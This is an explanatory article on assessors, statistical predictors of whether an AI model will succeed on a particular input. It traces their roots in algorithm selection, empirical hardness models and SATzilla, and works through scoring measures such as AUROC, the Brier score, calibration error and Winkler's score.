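# Predicting whether an AI model will succeed on a given input

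## What an assessor is and what it predicts

An assessor is a statistical model that estimates, before an AI system runs, the probability that the system will succeed on a particular input. Researchers train it on the results of the system's past tests. Suppose a language model correctly answers 80% of the questions on a mathematics benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers). An assessor can help a user who wants to know whether the model will correctly answer a single mathematics question.

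DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, averaged 79.8% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that this figure allows no informed estimate for a single problem, even when one problem is plainly very easy and another very hard. A user who knows only the average has to give every problem the same chance of success, about 80%. That forecast will be right on average over many problems from the benchmark, which hides how poor it is for any one of them. For example, if a model solves 98% of the easy half of a benchmark and 62% of the hard half, its average of 80% is too low for the easy half and too high for the hard half.

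The benchmark average becomes less reliable when the user's question comes from outside the benchmark. According to Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, the average extrapolates poorly even to other mathematical benchmarks. A model may also have solved some test items only because it had memorised them, in which case the score overstates its ability.

Reporting averages by domain does not go far enough, as Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond the high score*, a study of cooperation among AI agents. A system that scores 30% in one domain and 80% in another is not necessarily better at the second, because the second may contain easier items. The domain scores also don't carry over to new questions unless those questions have the same mix of difficulty.

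*Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) uses six imaginary self-driving systems to show that systems with the same average success rate can fail in different ways. Each completes 62.5% of its journeys. One fails on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger who looks at the map or out of the window can tell fairly well whether to get in. For two more, success depends on both conditions together. The last two fail in patterns that neither condition explains in any simple way. An assessor is an attempt to find patterns of failure where they exist.

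### The terms and the formula

An instance is a single input, such as a question, prompt or journey. A task is a collection of instances. For example, adding two numbers is a task, and "712+123=" is an instance of it. The subject model is the AI model whose success somebody wants to predict. The success label is the recorded result of running the subject model on an instance, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

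In an early experiment with language models, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022), in *Reject Before You Run*, studied data wrangling, which means putting untidy data into a standard format. In one instance, a model might have to convert the spreadsheet entry "Jul 2nd, 2019 13:37:37 (EDT)" to Central European time. The success label was 1 if the model's output matched the correct text exactly and 0 otherwise. Each run produced an evaluation record with three parts: a description of the model, the instance, and the result. Given a new record with the result missing, the assessor estimated the probability of success. In the paper's illustration, one date gets 0.87 and another in the same column gets 0.12.

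Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, introduced the assessor and gave it its notation:

R̂(r | π, μ)

Here π (pi) is the profile, or description, of the system; μ (mu) is the instance; and r is the result. The vertical bar means "given", and the hat over the R marks an estimate. The whole expression therefore stands for the estimated probability of result r, given this system and this instance. Tešić and colleagues spell out what it is an estimate of:

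R̂(r | π, μ) ≈ Pr(R(π, μ) = r)

where R(π, μ) is the score that the system actually obtains on the instance. If R̂(1 | π, μ) is 0.62, the assessor puts the chance of a correct answer at 62%, and that of a wrong one at 38%. The result need not be a matter of right or wrong. With a score on a continuous scale the assessor predicts that score instead, and Zhou, Casares and colleagues extend the idea to safety, fairness, response time and energy use.

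Even a perfect assessor would often have to predict a probability of success strictly between 0 and 1, because many AI systems are partly random and may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. More data cannot remove this uncertainty. Better methods can reduce the remaining uncertainty, which comes from the assessor having too few records or using features that leave out relevant information.

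In this notation, the benchmark average is a kind of assessor that leaves out μ, R̂(1 | π), and so gives the same number for every instance. How much including μ improves the forecast has to be measured case by case. Zhou, Casares and colleagues report one such measurement from a competition in which artificial agents had to find rewards in a simulated space. They used the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between forecast and result, so lower is better. Predicting the overall success rate for every agent scored 0.248, and predicting each agent's own average scored 0.176. A predictor that also used the features of each instance scored 0.148, and one restricted to the three most relevant features (the size of the reward, its distance and its position along one axis) scored 0.154. Most of the improvement in this competition came from knowing which agent was playing, and adding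 instance features cut the remaining error by about a sixth.

### Why it learns from test results

The title *Training on the Test Set* plays on the machine learning rule against training a model on the questions used to test it. If a model trained on them, a good score would show only that it had seen the answers. An assessor trains on those questions, but the subject model does not, so the subject model's test remains valid.

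An assessor learns from the subject model's results on data that the model never trained on, because these are the nearest available stand-in for its results on a future user's questions. A model can do far better on examples from its own training data than on new ones, because it has partly memorised them. An assessor that learned from those results would predict success nearly everywhere, so its forecasts would be unreliable on unfamiliar questions.

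The assessor must then be tested on records it was not trained on, which takes some care when there are several subject models. Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had results from many models on the same instances, with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. If one model's result on a date conversion had been in the assessor's training set and another model's result on the same conversion had been in its test set, the assessor could have scored well by memorizing that the item was hard. The researchers therefore put all the results for an instance in the same set.

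As Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo note in *100 instances is all you need* (2024), the assessor also cannot take the correct answer to the instance as an input, because a user who had that answer would have no reason to ask the model.

### From text to probability

A classifier takes numbers as input, so someone first has to convert the instance into numbers. One way is to define the features by hand. For data wrangling, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used 54 yes-or-no features that a simple program can compute from a piece of text, such as whether it contains a digit, starts with a digit or contains an @ sign. A prompt with two worked examples contains five pieces of text (two inputs, two outputs and the new input), so it has 270 features.

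Handmade features suit a narrow task but are hard to devise when questions can be about anything. The common alternative is an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model computes from a text to represent its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so two questions about the boiling points of liquids will be close together, and a question about contract law will be far from both. If the subject model failed on most of the recorded questions near a new one, that is a reason to expect it to fail on the new one too.

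With the numbers in hand, quite simple methods will do. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

The x's are the features, the w's their weights and b a constant. A total of 0 gives a probability of one half, a total of 2 gives about 0.88, and a total of −2 about 0.12. Training finds the weights that best fit the recorded results. This is enough for the self-driving system that fails on winding roads, where a single weight on windingness captures nearly everything, but it doesn't work for the last two of the six.

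A random forest can fit more irregular patterns. It is a collection of decision trees, each a sequence of questions about the features ("Does the text start with a digit? If so, does it contain a dot?") that ends in a prediction. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the records and considers only a random subset of the features when choosing each question, so the trees make different mistakes. The predicted probability of success is the share of trees that predict success. The data-wrangling assessor was a forest of 100 trees, much smaller than the language models whose success it predicted, the largest of which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

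These methods predict without explaining much. Tešić and colleagues warn against reading the weights of a logistic regression as a profile of the subject model's abilities, because an ability should stay the same whichever test measures it, but the weights change with the mix of instances in the records.

### Who predicts, and when

Assessors are anticipative, meaning they make their forecast before the subject model has produced any output. An answer verifier instead takes the finished answer as input and estimates whether it is correct. Zhou, Casares and colleagues concede that deciding after seeing the output is easier. But by then the user has paid for the run, and if the system is an agent that acts in the world, a check after the action may come too late.

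Unlike an assessor, a router chooses one of several models for a given instance. It may base that choice on assessors' probabilities, or learn to choose directly without estimating any.

A specific assessor serves a single subject model, so π never changes and can be left out of the formula. A generic assessor takes a description of the model as an input, so it can cover many models. The data-wrangling forest was a generic assessor that covered 26 language models (four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and 22 Google models). It received each model's identifier, size and type of architecture. A generic assessor can learn from all the models' results together and can compare two models' chances of success on the same instance. But it needs a description that captures how the models differ, and an identifier alone doesn't help with a model that was absent from the records.

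The subject model can also forecast its own success. In the older literature, self-assessment usually means the probability that a language model assigns to its own output. In the data-wrangling experiment, the GPT-3 models' own probabilities separated successes from failures slightly better than the assessor did. However, these probabilities are available only after the model has run, so they can't be used to avoid running it. Zhou, Casares and colleagues also object that a system has no access to other systems' results, which often indicate that an instance is hard, and that training one system both to perform well and to judge its own performance may make the two aims conflict.

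The remaining option is the user's own judgement, which most people rely on but which appears to be a weak guide. Zhou, Casares and colleagues describe experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people judged an AI system as they would judge a person. They distrusted it after one mistake on a question they thought easy, and trusted it too much after one success on a hard question. Their forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.25, the same as answering "50%" every time. People's ratings of a question's difficulty do help predict whether a language model will answer it correctly, but people make poor use of this information when deciding which answers to accept.

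Papers use different terms for assessors. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing assessors, also calls them score predictors, and *Predictable artificial intelligence* refers to a "base" system and the "alt" system that predicts its success. The original concept was narrower in one respect than current usage. According to the summary of the 2022 paper in *Assessor Feedback Mechanism for Machine Learning Model* (2024), an assessor had to work without access to the subject model's internals, which would exclude predictors that read a model's internal numerical state.

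### The uses proposed in 2022

The simplest use of an assessor is deciding whether to run the subject model at all, which Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call the anticipative reject option. The user multiplies the value of a correct result by the estimated probability of getting one, and sends the instance to a person instead if the cost of running the model is greater. They also suggest using assessors to pick the best model for each instance, add confidence estimates to systems that provide none, and identify which features make an instance difficult. According to *Assessor Feedback Mechanism for Machine Learning Model*, the original proposal also included using assessors to combine several models, explain how a system behaves, correct its outputs, and audit or certify it.

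An assessor's predictions can also be used together. An insurer that plans to run a thousand customer letters through a language model can average the predicted probabilities of success to estimate the success rate on those letters, which may differ considerably from the model's published score. The insurer can also sort the letters by probability and inspect those with the lowest.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues went further and proposed that every deployed AI system should come with its own assessor. A company would release a small predictor with its model, and a user's software would consult the predictor first. There was little evidence at the time that this would work. Their paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and illustrated the method with one simple classification problem. *Reject Before You Run*, which its authors believed to be the first study of assessors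 for language, followed within weeks and covered only one kind of task. Whoever tests the model would also need to keep the result on each instance, because an assessor learns from those results and they cannot be recovered from a published average.

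## Earlier methods for predicting which algorithm will succeed

Computer scientists predicted how well a program would do on a single input long before language models existed. They worked mostly on hard computational problems, such as scheduling and route planning, for which several good programs exist and none is best on every input. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues, 2018) calls this performance complementarity and reports that it occurs in practically every hard problem of this kind.

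Algorithms can differ greatly in which problems they solve. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *SATzilla*, gave seven programs thousands of logic problems, with a limit of 20 minutes on each. Of the problems that at least one program could solve, Kcnfs06 solved 81% of the randomly generated ones but only 13% of those from industry, while Eureka solved 40% of the random ones and 84% of the industrial ones. Their overall scores, 50% and 57%, do not show these differences.

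### Rice's framework

In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice turned the choice between such programs into a mathematical problem, which he called algorithm selection. His formulation has five parts:

- a problem space, which holds every instance x that might come up;
- a feature space, which holds the measurements f(x) that describe an instance;
- an algorithm space, which holds the available algorithms a;
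- a performance measure p(a, x), such as the time that algorithm a takes on instance x;
- a selection mapping S, which takes the features of an instance and returns an algorithm.

The aim is to find the S that gives the best overall performance p(S(f(x)), x) across the instances. For example, if the task is to sort lists of numbers, and the features are a list's length and how nearly sorted it is, S might be the rule "use insertion sort if the list is short or almost sorted, and merge sort otherwise". Because S uses only the features, it must choose the same algorithm for any two instances with matching features, even if they need different ones. The features must also be quick to compute, since measuring an instance should not take longer than solving it.

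Rice's p(a, x) and the assessor notation R(π, μ) both denote the result that a given system obtains on a given instance. Rice wanted to choose the best algorithm, whereas an assessor estimates the result. With an estimate for every algorithm, one can make Rice's choice by picking the algorithm with the best estimated result.

Rice's formulation gives no way to find S, and practical methods took another two decades or more. According to *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on meta-learning for algorithm selection* (Smith-Miles, 2008), machine learning researchers recognised in the early 1990s that S could be learned from data. They tried to predict which of their own algorithms would do best on a new dataset, and called the field meta-learning.

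### The single best solver and the oracle

Researchers judge a selector by comparing it with two reference points. The first is the single best solver, the algorithm with the best average performance over all the instances, which a user without a selector would run every time. The second is the oracle, or virtual best solver, an imaginary selector that always picks the best algorithm for each instance and takes no time to decide, so no real selector can beat it.

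The distance between the two is the most that selection could gain, and a selector's score is the share of that distance it covers:

share of gap closed = (T_single − T_selector) / (T_single − T_oracle)

Each T is an average run time. If the single best solver averages 400 seconds, the oracle 100 and the selector 175, the selector has closed 75% of the gap. Kerschke and colleagues report that the best selectors close 25% to 96% of the gap on combinatorial problems.

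The share can also be negative. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (Hutter, Xu and colleagues, 2012) cites a comparison in which selectors built with poor learning methods did worse than the single best solver. If one algorithm is best on every instance, the gap is zero and even perfect predictions of performance don't help in choosing one.

### Empirical hardness models

An empirical hardness model predicts how long a particular algorithm will take on a particular instance. Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and Shoham introduced the idea in 2002 in *Learning the Empirical Hardness of Optimization Problems* and set out the full method in *Empirical Hardness Models*. They tested it on combinatorial auctions, in which people bid on bundles of goods, such as a take-off slot at one airport together with a landing slot at another. The auctioneer has to find the set of bids that brings in the most money without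 selling anything twice. This problem is NP-complete, and every known algorithm for it takes exponentially growing time in the worst case. Many instances are still easy, but nobody had a good account of which ones.

The first two steps are to choose an algorithm and a source of instances. The researchers chose CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program, and treated it as a black box. They drew instances from ten generators, some of which imitate real auctions, such as those for land or transport links. In their main dataset they held the problem size at about 256 goods and 1,000 bids, because they already knew that larger problems are usually harder and wanted to find out what else makes an auction hard to solve.

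The researchers devised 37 features and kept 30 after removing the redundant ones. Many describe a graph in which each bid is a point and a line joins any two bids that cannot both win. Others come from solving an easier version of the problem, in which the auctioneer may accept a fraction of a bid, and measuring how far the answer is from whole numbers. Every feature had to be quick to compute and available for any auction, so they could not use the name of the generator.

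The fourth step, recording run times, takes the most computation. CPLEX took from 0.01 seconds to 22 hours per auction, and the three fixed-size datasets took about three years of processor time. A later dataset with auctions of varying size took almost nine more years, including runs of a second algorithm.

The last step is to fit a regression, a formula that turns features into a prediction:

log₁₀(run time) ≈ w₀ + w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ

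The f's are the features, and training chooses the weights w that minimize the squared errors. Without the logarithm, an error of one minute would count the same for an auction that takes a second to solve as for one that takes a day, so the fit would depend almost entirely on the hardest instances. On the logarithmic scale, an error of 1 means the prediction is too high or too low by a factor of ten.

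This linear formula predicted run time to within a factor of ten for 96% of the fixed-size test auctions, but for only 64% of those of varying size. Adding the products of every pair of features, which lets the effect of one feature depend on another, raised these figures to 98% and 93%. The average error on the varying-size auctions was then a factor of about 2.4 (0.38 in log base 10), which is quite accurate for run times that range from a fraction of a second to days.

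To find out what makes an auction hard, the researchers pruned the features. They built small models by adding whichever feature helped most at each step, and also tried removing and swapping features. They could not judge importance by the size of the weights, because features that rise and fall together can have huge weights that cancel out. A linear model with five features was nearly as accurate as the full one. Its most important feature was the largest number of other bids with which any one bid conflicts. CPLEX took longer on auctions with more conflicts, although one might expect them to be easier because conflicts leave fewer combinations to search.

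Leyton-Brown and colleagues stress that a model of this kind is valid only for the algorithm and the distribution of instances that produced its data. It may work on other instances, but this is not guaranteed. In assessor terminology, it is a specific assessor, and other kinds of auction are out of distribution (drawn from sources the predictor was not trained on).

Hutter and colleagues tested the approach much more widely, on 11 algorithms and 35 sets of instances from three types of problem. Random forests gave the best predictions overall. In one test, they predicted how long Minisat, a program for solving logic problems, would take on a mixture of competition problems. Its run times varied by almost six orders of magnitude, and the forest's predictions were typically off by less than a factor of three.

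The method's accuracy depends heavily on the instances. The random forest predicted CPLEX's run times to within about 5% on a set of instances that model how a woodpecker species spreads through protected land. On a very mixed set of public problems, its predictions for CPLEX were typically off by a factor of more than four. On the same set, an older regression method made a few predictions so extreme that its average error was meaningless.

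Some of this early work predicted whether a program would succeed. Hutter and colleagues describe research by Howe and co-authors on planning programs, which work out a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Howe's group used linear regression to estimate each program's run time and probability of success on a given problem. They then ran the programs in order of probability of success divided by expected time, so a quick program with a fair chance of success could run before a slow one with a good chance.

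### SATzilla

SATzilla, a selector built on empirical hardness models, showed that this approach could beat the best individual programs in open competition. It solves the satisfiability problem (SAT), which is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. For example, the formula "(a or not b) and (b or c)" is true when a and b are both true. Engineers check hardware and software designs by translating them into such formulas, often with hundreds of thousands of variables.

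The 2007 version of SATzilla described each formula with 48 features. The simplest are the number of variables, the number of clauses (the bracketed parts) and the ratio of clauses to variables. Leyton-Brown, Hoos and colleagues explain in *Understanding the Empirical Hardness of NP-Complete Problems* that random formulas with three variables per clause almost always have a solution if they have far fewer than 4.26 clauses per variable, and almost never do if they have far more. The hardest formulas lie near that value. But even at exactly 4.26, a leading solver's run times varied by a factor of more than 100, so the ratio alone is not enough to predict run time. Other features measure how the clauses share variables and how evenly each variable appears in plain and negated form. Probing features record how far simple solvers get in about a second.

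Xu and colleagues trained the system on formulas from earlier competitions. They ran seven solvers on each formula and stopped any run that reached 1,200 seconds. Stopped runs would have taken longer than that, so recording their times as 1,200 seconds would have made the predictions too low. They therefore first fitted a model using 1,200 seconds for these runs, then used it to estimate how long the runs would have taken. They refitted the model with those estimates and repeated the process until the estimates converged.

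Each solver had its own model for predicting run time. Formulas with a solution behave differently from those without one, so the system also estimated which kind each formula was and combined two versions of the model accordingly. On random formulas, this estimate was right 94% of the time. The researchers then tried every subset of the seven solvers and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of formulas. For the general version, which covered all types of formula, this left five solvers. Dropping a solver can help because the predictions are imperfect, so a solver that is rarely the best may be chosen by mistake more often than correctly.

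Given a new formula, the general version works as follows:

1. It runs one solver for five seconds and another for two. These presolvers are there for the easy formulas, and the first of them alone solved 43% of the researchers' collection.
2. If the formula is still unsolved, it computes the features. If that takes more than 60 seconds, it gives up on prediction and runs a fixed backup solver.
3. It predicts the run time of each remaining solver and runs the one with the lowest prediction. If that solver crashes, it runs the next.

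In the researchers' own tests on all types of formula, SATzilla averaged 159 seconds, including the time for presolving and computing features, compared with 389 for the single best solver, and it solved 20% more formulas. In the 2007 SAT Competition, which had more than 30 entrants, its versions won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze. It won five medals again in 2009, and in the 2012 SAT Challenge it came first in three of the four categories it entered and second in the other. The competitions were a demanding test because the organisers chose the formulas, but SATzilla was trained on formulas from earlier rounds of the same event, so the new ones were probably not very different.

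The predictions behind these medals were fairly crude. Hutter and colleagues note that the regression method in the 2007 and 2009 versions was often off by about a factor of ten. That was good enough because a selector only has to rank solvers correctly when their running times differ substantially. Choosing a solver that takes 60 seconds over one that takes 50 wastes only ten seconds, and even a rough prediction can distinguish a solver that takes one second from one that takes an hour.

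Later designs moved away from predicting run time. Xu and colleagues built a version of SATzilla that predicted each solver's competition score on a formula, with a score of zero for a failed run. It solved 98% of the random test formulas, compared with 78% for the single best solver. The 2012 version used a classifier to pick a solver directly, trained so that worse mistakes counted for more. Nikolić (2011), in *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT*, presented a selector that finds the most similar formulas in the training data and chooses a solver based on the results there, and described it as simpler and more efficient than SATzilla. Some routers for language models likewise predict each model's score, while others pick a model directly or use results on similar inputs.

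### Search engines and computer vision

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, developed query performance prediction, which estimates how good the results for a query are before anyone has judged them. *Predicting Query Performance* (Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft, 2002) proposed the clarity score, which compares how often each word occurs in the top-ranked documents with how often it occurs in the whole collection. The query "jaguar" may return pages about cars mixed with pages about animals, so the vocabulary is less distinctive and the score is low. On several standard test collections, queries with higher clarity scores tended to have better results. The search engine has to run before the score can be computed, so the method is not anticipative, unlike an assessor.

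Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014) built something much closer to an assessor in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*. They trained a predictor on features of images and a vision system's recorded accuracy on those images. The predictor then estimated whether the system was likely to fail on a new image, without using the system's output. The same simple approach worked for several quite different systems, including one that labels the regions of a picture and one that estimates the position of the camera.

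### What carried over to language models

Assessors for language models use the same basic method as empirical hardness models, and the single best solver and the oracle are still the reference points for any method that chooses between models. But three things have changed.

Predictors used to estimate run time, but now they usually estimate correctness. Anyone can check a SAT solver's solution by putting the values into the formula, and a solver that fails normally runs out of time, which is easy to notice. A language model normally returns an answer whether it is right or wrong. SATzilla's presolvers therefore have no direct equivalent, because trying a quick solver first works only if one can tell whether it succeeded. The same is true of running several systems in parallel and stopping when one finishes. Correctness also carries less information than run time. A predictor can learn a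 lot from the difference between a successful run of one second and one of 900 seconds, but two correct answers are both recorded as 1.

The oracle is also harder to interpret when it measures correctness. For language models, it counts a question as solved if any available model answered it correctly, even by luck. If ten models guess independently on multiple-choice questions with four options, each is right 25% of the time, but at least one is right on about 94% of the questions. No selector could close any of this gap between the best single model and the oracle, because nothing about a question indicates which model will guess correctly. With real models, only part of the gap comes from luck, but no selector can close that part.

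The features have changed too. According to Leyton-Brown and colleagues, there is no known automatic way to construct a good set of features, so an expert has to design them for each type of problem. Leyton-Brown, Hoos and colleagues estimate that this would take a few days for a new type. That is manageable for auctions and logical formulas but not for the open-ended questions people ask language models, so assessors often use embeddings instead. However, SATzilla's designers chose features they expected to be related to difficulty, while an embedding represents meaning. A request to multiply two one-digit numbers is close in meaning to a request to multiply two twelve-digit numbers, but it is much easier. The researchers also used their five auction features to learn why an instance is hard, which is much harder to do with an embedding.

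Finally, the set of language models changes much faster than the set of solvers did. SATzilla's designers could collect run times for a fixed group of solvers and update the group between competitions. New language models now appear every few weeks, and each one needs test results before a predictor of the same kind can cover it. Leyton-Brown, Hoos and colleagues acknowledge that a statistical model cannot describe algorithms that nobody has invented yet.

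A run-time predictor can work on unseen versions of a program if the versions differ only in their adjustable settings. CPLEX has 76 of these settings, which allow an astronomical number of versions. A random forest given both the settings and the features of the instance could predict the run time of a new version on a new instance, with a typical error of about a factor of three. This works because the settings specify exactly how one version differs from another. Language models from different companies share no such list of settings, so a generic assessor needs some other description of each model.

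## How to score predictions of success

Researchers score an assessor by comparing its probabilities with the subject model's results on new instances. No single metric measures everything a user may want from the forecasts. An assessor may rank instances well by their chance of success even though all its probabilities are far too low. Another assessor's probabilities may match the overall success rate exactly but not help a user distinguish likely successes from likely failures.

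Ten invented instances are enough to work out the common measures by hand. The subject model succeeds on six of them. For each instance, the last column gives the model's accuracy if a user accepts that instance and all those above it and rejects the rest.

| Predicted probability | Result | Accuracy down to this row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.85 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 75% |
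| 0.7 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 83% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 71% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 60% |

The assessor made two bad forecasts: it gave 80% to an instance that failed and 30% to one that succeeded.

### Discrimination: AUROC

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random success had a higher predicted probability than a random failure:

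AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (successes × failures)

Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The failure at 0.8 ranks above three successes (0.7, 0.6 and 0.3), and the failure at 0.4 ranks above one (0.3). The other 20 pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83.

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1 whatever the subject model's accuracy. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing assessors of different models.

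But AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If the assessor halved every probability in the table, AUROC would still be 0.83, even though the forecasts would average 29% for a model that succeeds 60% of the time. AUROC also counts every misordered pair equally, but a user who plans to accept only the top tenth of instances cares much more about a failure near the top of the list than one in the middle.

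### The Brier score

The Brier score does depend on the probabilities themselves. With p for a prediction and y for its result, the formula is:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The assessor's Brier score in the example is 0.1625. The two bad forecasts contribute 0.64 and 0.49 to the sum of squared errors, about 70% of the total of 1.625. Always predicting 0.6, the model's average success rate, would score 0.24, so the assessor clearly does better than that baseline. If its probabilities were halved, the assessor would score 0.276, which is worse than the baseline, even though the ranking of the inputs would be the same.

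The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true estimate. If a model has a 60% chance of succeeding on an input, the expected penalty is 0.24 for a forecast of 0.6 and 0.33 for a forecast of 0.9. In general, if an event has probability p, forecasting q instead of p adds (q − p)² to the expected penalty.

Because the Brier score squares errors, mistakes in probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely change it. An assessor that predicts a 99.9% chance of success when the true chance is 99% understates the risk of failure tenfold, but this raises its expected Brier score by less than 1%. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual result. The same mistake raises the expected logarithmic score by about a quarter, so this score is the better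 choice where rare failures matter.

A good Brier score may also result only from the model being accurate. If a model succeeds on 95% of instances, an assessor that always predicts 0.95 scores 0.0475. This is far better than 0.1625, even though the assessor cannot distinguish the instances where the model succeeds from those where it fails.

### Splitting the Brier score into calibration and refinement

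The Brier score mixes two qualities. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and refinement is the uncertainty that remains once the probabilities agree with the frequencies. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) gives the split for an assessor that uses K distinct probabilities:

Brier = (1/N) Σ nₖ(qₖ − fₖ)² + (1/N) Σ nₖfₖ(1 − fₖ)

Here nₖ is the number of instances that received probability qₖ, and fₖ is the share of them that succeeded. The first sum is the calibration part and the second the refinement part, and lower is better for both. Refinement is low when the success rates fₖ are near 0 or 1. *Calibeating* (2022) describes it as the lowest Brier score that anyone could reach by replacing each probability qₖ with a better number while keeping the same groups of instances.

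The formula does not work on the ten instances without grouping. Every probability occurs only once, so each fₖ is 0 or 1, refinement is 0, and the whole 0.1625 counts as miscalibration. A refinement of 0 would mean that the assessor separates successes from failures perfectly, which it does not. One has to group similar predictions first, and the result depends on the grouping.

*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) recommends using isotonic regression to form the groups from the data. This method finds the probabilities that best fit the results without falling as the original predictions rise. It groups neighbours that are out of order and gives them a shared value. In the example, the instances at 0.3 and 0.4 are out of order and both get 0.5, while those at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 get two thirds. The top three get 1 and the bottom two get 0.

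These fitted values have a Brier score of 0.117, which is the refinement part. The remaining 0.046 is miscalibration. Refinement can in turn be written as the score of the constant forecast, 0.24, minus 0.123 for discrimination, so that

0.1625 ≈ 0.046 − 0.123 + 0.24

With only ten results, the fit picks up chance patterns, and both the 0.046 and the 0.123 are probably too high. The split is much more reliable on a large test set, where it can be used to decide what to fix. Miscalibration is easy to reduce by fitting a correction on some spare records, while poor discrimination usually requires better features or more data.

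Resin also shows that choosing a method for its calibration alone can make predictions much less accurate. He re-examined a method that sorts a classifier's probabilities into bins and replaces each one with the observed frequency in its bin. Earlier researchers had reported that it gave the best calibration without the usual last step, which makes the class probabilities add up to 1. Resin applied it to seven image classifiers that sort photographs into 100 categories. Average calibration error fell by more than 90%, but the Brier score rose to over 2.5 times its former value, and accuracy dropped from 78% to 48%. Isotonic regression, with some smoothing and with the last step restored, improved calibration slightly with almost no loss of accuracy.

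### Expected calibration error

Many papers on machine learning report calibration separately, as the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the predictions into bins and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of successes there:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |success rate in bin b − average prediction in bin b|

Suppose we split the predictions into two bins, below and above 0.5. The four low predictions average 0.25, and one of the four instances succeeded, so the gap is zero. The six high predictions average 0.8, and their success rate is 0.83. ECE is therefore 0.02, which suggests nearly perfect calibration.

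For the same assessor and results, it is 0.18 with five bins of equal width and 0.32 with ten. Both figures are calculated by putting a prediction on the boundary between two bins into the lower one. If it goes into the upper one, the five-bin figure becomes 0.22.

Larger test sets make binned estimates of calibration error more accurate, but do not remove the error entirely. In a wide bin, predictions that are too high can cancel out predictions that are too low, which hides both errors. Narrow bins hold few instances, so their success rates are noisy, and the noise looks like miscalibration. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that binned estimates from a limited sample can come out too high or too low, and that more bins do not always help. According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the best number of bins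 grows only with the cube root of the number of test instances, so eight times as much data justifies twice as many bins.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is especially awkward to measure when language models give their own confidence, because they use very few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 mostly gave a confidence of 90, 95 or 100 out of 100 for its answers on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. Its ECE differed by up to about 13% depending on whether it was calculated with 10 or 20 bins.

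ECE also doesn't measure discrimination. Always predicting 0.6 in the example gives a perfect ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5. A bad ECE also doesn't mean much if nobody has tried to correct the probabilities. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.63 for one confidence measure. Fitting a logistic curve from the measure to the probability of success, using a separate set of questions, reduced ECE to 0.013. The curve can only stretch or squeeze the scale, so it added no information about which answers were right. ECE is therefore best read alongside AUROC or the Brier score, and with the number and placement of the bins.

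### Comparing assessors of different models: Winkler's score

An assessor's Brier score is hard to compare with that of another model's assessor, because the score to beat depends on the model's accuracy. It is 0.24 for a model that is right 60% of the time and 0.0475 for one that is right 95% of the time. Winkler's score, which the statistician Robert Winkler introduced in 1994, corrects for this. Let c be the subject model's accuracy on the test set. Each instance scores

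- [(1 − c)² − (1 − p)²] / d if the model succeeded,
- [c² − p²] / d if it failed,

where d is c² if p is at most c, and (1 − c)² if p is above c. The final score is the average. A perfect assessor gets 1, one that always predicts c gets 0, and one that does worse than this gets a negative score.

With c = 0.6, the success predicted at 0.95 scores 0.98 and the failure predicted at 0.8 scores −1.75. The average over the ten instances is 0.30. A simpler correction, one minus the ratio of the two Brier scores, gives a similar figure here, 1 − 0.1625/0.24 = 0.32.

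Winkler's score can swing widely when a model almost always fails, because d is then tiny for low predictions. If c is 0.1, one success that the assessor had given zero probability subtracts 19 points, as much as 19 perfect forecasts add. Like the Brier score, Winkler's score also mixes calibration with discrimination, so a low value may come from poor calibration or poor discrimination.

### Scoring the model and the assessor together

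If a model always fails, an assessor that always gives it a 0% chance of success has a perfect Brier score and ECE, both 0, but the pair of model and assessor is useless. AUROC is undefined here because there are no successes to compare with the failures. Ranking pairs by the quality of the predictions alone would put the worst possible model first, and developers could improve their ranking by making a model fail more consistently. Measures that score the pair avoid this because they count the successes a user obtains.

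The accuracy-rejection curve plots the subject model's accuracy on the accepted instances against the share of instances the user rejects. The last column of the table, read from the bottom up, gives the accuracies on this curve. Accuracy is 60% when the user rejects nothing and reaches 100% when the user rejects 70% of instances.

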